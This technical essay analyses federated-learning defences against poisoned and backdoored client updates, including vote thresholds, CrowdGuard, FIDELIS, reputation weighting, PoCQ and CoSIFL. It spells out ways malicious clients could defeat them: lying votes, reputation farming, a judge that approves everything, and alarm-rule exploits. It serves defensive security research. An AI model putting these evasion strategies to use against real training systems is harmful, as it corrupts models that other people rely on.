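| Objections from ten honest voters | One replaced by a liar | Two replaced | Three replaced |
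|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 78% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| 7 | 0% | 0% | 29% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An adapted model that drew five objections counts as a success for BaFFLe in the published tests. If three of the ten voters were liars, the most the published limit allows, the server would accept that model 92% of the time. Lowering q to 4 reduces the acceptance rate to 50%. At q = 3 the server would catch more of these models, but the three liars could block every clean model.

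If the false-alarm rate really is about 19%, three malicious voters could also block 40% of clean models at q = 5, compared with the 2.6% that BaFFLe's voters rejected when none were malicious. Raising q to 7 would reduce this to about 3%, but the server would then reject a backdoored model only if all seven honest voters spotted the backdoor.

Recounting old votes shows a threshold's effect on only one round at a time. Over many rounds, each accepted backdoor becomes part of the history that voters use for comparison, and each rejection changes which model the clients train next. The malicious clients could also time their attacks for rounds in which many of them are voting. Measuring these effects would take full training runs in which the same group both poisons models and lies when voting on them.

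## Do other voting rules tolerate more liars than a fixed count?

A server that counts objections gets only their total from each vote. If half of the voters may be lying, no rule can decide reliably from their verdicts, and honest mistakes lower the limit to J/(1 + J) when the liars know whether the model is poisoned. To tolerate more liars, a rule must use information that the count leaves out. Researchers have tried verdicts on each client's update, the voters' past conduct, the measurements behind each vote and the accuracy of the voters' own models. Some of these help against one of the two harms, but almost all require someone to see individual updates, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent.

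### A separate vote on each update

If voters could test each client's trained model separately, the server could drop the models they reject and average the rest, instead of discarding the whole round as BaFFLe must.

Voting on each update separately helps most when attacks are frequent. If 20 of 100 clients poison their updates whenever they can, a server that holds one vote on the whole model loses about nine rounds in ten. With separate votes, it loses only the poisoned updates, which are about two in ten of all updates.

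Separate votes help less against wrongful rejections. In the earlier example with a = 0.05, b = 0.2 and q = 5, liars and mistakes together block 5.9% of clean models. At the same error rates, separate votes would reject 5.9% of honest updates, so the same amount of honest work would be lost, but spread over more rounds. The error rates could also rise or fall. A backdoor is easier to spot in the attacker's own model than after averaging, but an honest client's model reflects one person's data and looks odder than the average of ten.

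The safe range of q for each vote is still m + 1 to n − m. At q = 5, six liars among ten voters could block every honest update and pass all of their own, so the new model would contain only the liars' updates.

Separate votes let the server compare voters with each other, because it sees ten verdicts from each voter instead of one. Suppose a = b = 0.25 and the liars invert the truth on every update. Two honest voters then agree on 62.5% of updates, while an honest voter and a liar agree on only 25%. With enough updates, the server can sort the voters into two groups and follow the larger one. This works for any minority of liars, whereas counting the votes on each update separately would fail once liars made up a third of the voters.

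But liars can keep records much like everyone else's by judging nine updates honestly and lying only to pass the tenth. If 35% of voters lie and 75% of the honest voters object, only 0.65 × 0.75 = 49% of all voters object to the poisoned update, so it passes a majority vote.

*CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2024) compares voters in this way. Each validating client runs its own data through the global model and every submitted model, and records the outputs of the hidden layers, which are the intermediate steps between input and prediction. It measures how far each model's outputs have moved from the global model's, then divides this by the same distance for the model it trained itself. A backdoor that changes the final prediction must also change some of the hidden-layer outputs, so poisoned models should stand out. The client removes outliers and repeats the test until none remain,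 then reports the models it removed. The server clusters the clients' reports in two stages to limit the influence of false ones.

In tests on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, CrowdGuard caught every poisoned model and accepted every honest one when 5% to 45% of the models were poisoned. In one comparison, it cut backdoor accuracy from 80% to 0% and left accuracy on the main task at 62%, the same as without an attack. These figures describe the final decisions, so they don't show how often individual voters erred or how close any vote came to failing. Rieger and colleagues also assume that 51% of clients are honest, so the clustering does not raise the limit above one half.

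#### The conflict with secure aggregation

Someone has to see individual models to test them, and secure aggregation prevents this. Rieger and colleagues criticize earlier defences for giving the server this access. Sending the models to other clients could be worse, since some of those clients are malicious.

CrowdGuard's solution is to use enclaves, which are protected parts of a processor. The machine's owner can't read what is inside an enclave, and the enclave can prove to others what program it is running. The models travel between enclaves on the clients and an enclave on the server, and only the reports and the final average come out. An enclave should run the test as written, but the client still supplies the data, which is presumably why the server has to guard against false reports.

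This replaces secure aggregation's cryptographic protection of single updates with trust in a chip. It also supports another of the defence's assumptions, that the attacker never sees the honest models. Anyone who could read an enclave's memory would get both the private updates and the information needed to disguise a poisoned one. Checking models takes a moderate amount of time. An earlier version of the paper, *CrowdGuard* (2022), reports that a client needs 29.5 seconds on average to check 20 models. That may be acceptable for a few hospitals with good computers but would be a heavier burden on phones.

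A server without enclaves could run secure aggregation within small groups and hold a vote on each group's sum. If 5% of clients are malicious, a round with 50 trainers contains no malicious clients only 8% of the time, but a group of five contains none 77% of the time. The server would lose about a quarter of the groups instead of nearly every round, although a sum of five updates hides each person's update less well than a sum of 50.

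#### One judge for all voters

*FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025) leaves the updates visible. Clients post their trained models to a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant can alter, and every client votes on every model. A model enters the average only if more than half of the clients vote for it. With 100 clients, a model needs 51 votes in favour, so 50 votes against are enough to reject it (q = 50).

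The clients all vote using the same judge model rather than their private data. This model is a program that looks for unusual patterns in 45 statistics describing how a public dataset would change the submitted model. Honest clients should therefore all reach the same verdict. The vote can then withstand any minority of liars, as if honest voters never erred, but when the judge model is wrong, all the honest clients are wrong too.

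The judge often flags honest updates. With a quarter of the clients malicious, it caught 95% to 100% of their updates in longer training runs, but its F1 score, which also counts false alarms, was only 70% to 75%. At that score, if it caught all 25 poisoned updates among 100, it would also flag 17 to 21 of the 75 honest ones. A defence that discarded a whole round over one flagged update could not work with this judge, but a vote on individual updates can tolerate losing a quarter of the honest ones.

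The final model's accuracy stayed above 98% with up to 35% malicious clients. This is weak evidence for the vote, because the task was to tell cats from dogs with a network already trained on other pictures. The attackers only relabelled some dogs as cats, and Carney and colleagues don't report accuracy under the same attack without a defence.

The method for choosing the judge also has a serious flaw. Every client trains a candidate, the clients test all the candidates on clean data, and the candidate that passes with the most clients becomes the judge. A candidate that labels everything clean would pass every test. One malicious client could submit such a candidate and vote against all the others, so its candidate would get n votes and the honest ones at most n − 1. The judge would then approve every poisoned update, and the majority vote would offer no protection. Testing the candidates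 on some poisoned updates as well would fix this, at least for known attacks.

#### Rankings instead of verdicts

*FedReview* (2024) describes a vote in which randomly chosen reviewers rank the updates. Each reviewer computes every update's loss, a measure of error, on its own training data. Unusually large losses give an estimate of how many updates are poisoned, and a majority vote combines the rankings. A ranking gives more information than a yes-or-no vote because it shows which update a reviewer would drop first. But a narrow backdoor hardly changes the loss on ordinary data, so it may rank among the honest updates, just as it may escape BaFFLe's test.

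Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023), in *FLShield*, also use clients' data to check each trained model before it enters the average. They report that FLShield resists poisoning, even by an attacker who knows the defence, and protects clients against gradient inversion, a way of reconstructing private data from updates. If that protection holds up, FLShield avoids part of the conflict with secure aggregation, although it still tests a client's model rather than the sum.

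### Weighting votes by reputation

If the server can recognize voters from earlier rounds, it can give more weight to those who have behaved well. With weight wᵢ for voter i, a safe threshold exists in expected counts when

total weight of the liars < sum of wᵢ · Jᵢ over the honest voters

This is the condition for an ordinary vote, with weights included. Suppose there are six honest voters with J = 0.5. At equal weights, they can withstand two liars. If each honest voter has weight 0.85 and each liar has weight 0.5, the honest voters can withstand five liars, because 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 is less than 6 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 2.55. If the liars raise their own weight to 0.85, the number drops back to two.

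*OpenCLAW-Nexus* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses weights of about this size in a network with no central server. A participant's reputation is α/(α + β), where α counts its good updates and β its bad ones. Both start at 1, so newcomers have a reputation of 0.5. Each round the system multiplies both by 0.95 and adds 1 to α or β, so older updates gradually count for less. At least three evaluators decide by majority whether an update was good, by checking whether it improves accuracy on separate parts of a public set of 5,000 pictures.

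#### What a high acceptance quorum does

The network accepts a proposal if the voters who approve hold a large enough share of the total reputation. The required share depends on what is at stake:

| Proposal | Share needed to accept | Liars' share that can block it | Liars' share that can pass it alone | q for ten equal voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a training round | 67% | just over 33% | 67% | 4 |
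| Saved version of the model | 75% | just over 25% | 75% | 3 |
| Change to the model's design | 80% | just over 20% | 80% | 3 |
| Change to the protocol | 90% | just over 10% | 90% | 2 |

A 90% quorum protects better than a 67% quorum against bad proposals getting through, but it lets liars with just over 10% of the weight block a good one. The last column converts each quorum into q, the number of objections needed to reject, and the strictest quorum corresponds to a very low q.

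High quorums also leave little room for honest mistakes. If honest voters wrongly object to 15% of clean models, a clean model gets approval from 85% of the voting weight on average even when nobody lies, so it would usually miss a 90% quorum. Liars could block a typical clean model with about 12% of the weight under a 75% quorum, or about 21% under a 67% quorum.

Jia and colleagues prove a safety result for this vote about a different danger, that the network finalizes two conflicting updates in the same round of voting. They show that this can't happen if malicious voters hold less than 1 − Q of the weight, where Q is the required share. Each update needs a share Q, and honest voters support at most one of the two, so both can pass only if malicious voters vote for both and hold at least 2Q − 1 of the weight. That is 34% for Q = 67% and 80% for Q = 90%.

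The result ensures that everyone ends up with the same model, which matters in a network without a server, but that model can still be poisoned. The proof holds even if the honest voters all miss a backdoor and approve the model unanimously.

#### Fake identities

Reputation works best against an attacker who creates many new identities, known as Sybils. Jia and colleagues tested their reputation-based vote on a network of about 1,000 machines with 300 Sybils. It reached the right decision 84.2% of the time, compared with 62.8% for a rule that made newcomers solve a computing puzzle before voting and 47.6% for voting power based on a fixed stake.

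With a reputation of 0.5, against 0.85 for honest machines, 300 Sybils hold 15% of the weight if they join 1,000 honest machines, or 20% if they replace 300 of them. Jia and colleagues describe the test both ways. Even with equal weights, the Sybils would hold at most 30%, less than the 33% needed to block a training round, so honest mistakes or missing votes must have contributed to the 15.8% of wrong decisions. The published rate counts blocked good models and accepted bad ones together, and it comes from single runs.

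A decision counted as right if it matched the model's accuracy on the public pictures, so a backdoored model that kept its accuracy would count as good. In a separate test that included backdoors, Jia and colleagues reported accuracy on ordinary pictures but not how often the backdoor worked. The evidence therefore supports reputation as a defence against crude damage and against Sybils who block good models, but not against missed backdoors.

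#### Liars who earn a reputation first

An attacker can also behave well until its reputation is high, which Jia and colleagues call "reputation farming". Under their formula, five good updates in a row raise a newcomer's reputation from 0.5 to 0.87. A cooling-off period of 100 rounds keeps new identities out of the votes with high quorums, but an attacker can wait that long. If an established client with a reputation of 0.85 turns malicious, its reputation falls below 0.5 after 11 bad updates in a row and below 0.3, where it loses its vote, after 21.

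A client that trains honestly but votes dishonestly may lose no reputation, because the formula scores updates and not votes. The system looks for pairs of voters whose votes are suspiciously similar, but honest voters who judge correctly also vote alike. Testing all 499,500 pairs among 1,000 voters at the stated 1% significance level would also flag about 5,000 pairs by chance.

The published algorithm also updates reputations only after the voters approve a model, so liars with just over a third of the weight could block every round and keep that weight indefinitely. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved the system keeps making progress when reputations and membership change, and that attackers who change their behaviour need further analysis.

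A server with secure aggregation can't score updates, so it would have to score votes, perhaps by whether each one matched the final decision. This fails against malicious voters who lie only when they have enough votes to win. Their votes would always match the decision, and the honest voters who approved a clean model would lose reputation.

Building a reputation from votes would also be slow. With a factor of 0.95, a reputation reflects about the last 20 results, and a client that votes once in ten rounds needs about 200 rounds to cast 20 votes.

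### Votes that others can check

Nobody can check a vote in BaFFLe without seeing the private data it depends on. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) avoids this by basing votes on the updates alone. Its network has no server. For each update, a public rule that nobody can influence picks four to six other clients as validators. Before showing them the update, the client that trained it publishes a hash of the update and a summary of how much each part of the model changed. The hash is a short fingerprint that no longer matches if the update changes. In the experiments, the summary is four numbers for about 1.66 million parameters.

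Each validator compares the update with the median of the other updates it holds, in two ways:

- The validator rejects the update if at least two of the four parts changed more than 2.5 times as much as the median, or less than a tenth as much.
- It also rejects the update if its direction is opposed to the median direction (a cosine similarity below −0.1).

The validator publishes its measurements along with its vote. Anyone can recompute the size test, because the sizes are public. The direction test requires the updates themselves, so a client that loses the vote can challenge a validator, which must then disclose the updates. If the measurements are false or the validator doesn't respond, the network removes the validator permanently. A client whose challenge fails loses reputation. The remaining votes count in proportion to reputation, and an update needs more than half the weight to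 pass.

Abed and colleagues tested this with 20 clients, some of whom voted against every update they saw. Without any attack, the model's accuracy was 77.6%.

| Lying validators | Poisoning clients | Liars removed | Honest clients excluded | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 76.7% |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 76.8% |
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 75.8% |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 67.7% |

This is direct evidence about lying voters, which the BaFFLe experiments lack. But the liars were easy to catch because their votes contradicted public numbers. A more careful liar would publish a false direction, and the network would discover it only if someone challenged it.

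In the last row, the poisoning clients used an attack designed to look normal. All four stayed in the network after the lying validators were suspended. Four honest clients were also suspended, so the poisoners made up 40% of the ten remaining clients, up from 20% of the original network.

#### False approvals go unchallenged

A client can make a challenge only when its own update is voted down. A liar who falsely approves a poisoned update's direction therefore goes unchallenged, because the client that submitted the update benefits from the lie. Checkable votes greatly reduce wrongful rejections but do much less to stop poisoned updates from being accepted.

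Suppose the attacker reverses an update, which leaves all the sizes unchanged, and five validators with equal reputations vote on it. Three false approvals are enough to accept it. If four of the 20 clients are malicious, the other three malicious clients all land on the committee about 1% of the time. If eight are malicious, the committee has at least three liars 24% of the time. The tests of lying validators covered only false rejections.

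#### What the checks cost

The committee sees each update in full, so secure aggregation is impossible. After a challenge, the validator also has to disclose its own update and those of the other clients it used for comparison, about five in all, so that anyone can repeat the calculation. Most of those clients had no part in the dispute. An attacker could submit a bad update on purpose and challenge the rejection to see other clients' updates, though it would lose some reputation.

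The network also loses the advantage of private test data. With four attackers among 20 clients and uneven data, it excluded 93% of updates with added random noise and 91% of reversed ones, but 7.5%, 5% and none of the updates from the three attacks designed to stay within the normal range. All of these attacks were meant to damage the model in general, so the results don't measure how well the network excludes backdoors. A backdoored update trained to look normal could get past both checks too.

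Checking removes the limit on anonymous votes for the size test, because anyone can redo the calculation, however many validators lie about it. But the calculation compares each update with a median of clients' updates, which a malicious majority can move, so the limit of one half now applies to those updates instead of the votes. When eight of 20 clients reversed their updates, accuracy was still 77.6%. When ten did, accuracy fell to 13.2% and the network excluded 96% of honest updates.

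### Comparing clients who object with those who stay silent

When clients disagree about a model, the server could check which of them have better models of their own. *CoSIFL* (Xie, Zhang and Yin, 2025) does this to decide whether to believe an alarm. It follows Siren (Guo et al., 2021), a defence in which clients raise alarms, and its successor Siren+ (2024), which adds random noise to protect privacy.

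Each client tests the new global model on private data and compares its accuracy with that of the model it trained last time. If the global model is worse by more than a set margin, the client raises an alarm and continues from its own model. The server then uses the accuracy of the clients' models to choose among three responses:

1. If nobody raises an alarm, it keeps the global model.
2. If the clients who raise an alarm all have similar accuracy, it compares their best model with the best model among the silent clients. If the silent clients' best is about as good or better, it dismisses the alarms and uses only the silent clients' updates. Otherwise it goes back to the previous global model and uses only the updates of those who raised the alarm.
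3. If their accuracies differ widely, it assumes that the global model is poisoned. It goes back to the previous one, ignores all silent clients and trusts the most accurate of the rest.

Suppose "similar" means within 5% of the best. If three clients raise an alarm and their models are 90%, 89% and 88% accurate, the server checks whether the silent clients' best model reaches 85.5% accuracy. It accepts the alarms if that model is 60% accurate and dismisses them if it is 87% accurate. The server doesn't count the clients on each side, so a few honest clients with good models can overrule a large malicious group.

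Xie and colleagues tested the system with 10%, 40% and 80% malicious clients and report that it did better than Siren+ and several other defences at all three levels. In another test, they left the model undefended for ten rounds while attackers damaged it, then switched the defence on. Accuracy recovered to about 90% by round 50. Their theoretical analysis assumes fewer than half the clients are malicious, so it doesn't cover the 80% result. They describe in detail how the malicious clients tampered with updates, but not how those clients used the alarm.

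#### How few liars it takes

Ignoring the numbers also makes the rule easy to exploit. Two liars could both raise an alarm about a clean model, one with a 90% accurate model and the other with a deliberately bad one at 30%. Their accuracies differ widely, so the third response applies. The server discards the clean global model and every silent client's update, and builds the next model from the accurate liar's update alone. Two liars would be enough whether there were ten clients or 50. BaFFLe's vote with q = 5 would need at least five liars, unless honest voters mistakenly voted with them.

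A single liar might be enough to save a poisoned model. Suppose nine honest clients, whose own models have similar accuracy, notice a backdoor and raise an alarm. The tenth client, which planted the backdoor, stays silent, and its model is just as accurate on ordinary data. The server dismisses all nine alarms and uses only the attacker's update. With very uneven data, the honest clients' accuracies might differ enough to trigger the third response instead, which would reject the poisoned model.

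These attacks follow from the published rules. Xie and colleagues include a penalty that eventually bans clients the server judges malicious, but the penalty relies on the same judgments, so in the second example it would fall on the nine honest clients.

#### The evidence the server needs

The server needs the accuracy of every client's model, but Xie and colleagues don't specify which data it uses to measure this. If clients report their own accuracy, liars can claim any figure. If the server measures it, the server needs a test set that represents everyone's data and access to individual models, which rules out secure aggregation. CoSIFL can add noise to updates to protect privacy, but the noise also makes the models less accurate and therefore harder to compare.

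A reliable test set would give the server information that liars can't control, so the server could recognize ordinary damage even if most clients were malicious. It could also test the global model directly instead of holding a vote. To detect a backdoor, the test set would have to include either the attacker's chosen inputs, which the defender doesn't know, or enough ordinary pictures to reveal the backdoor's side effects, and the server may not have that many.
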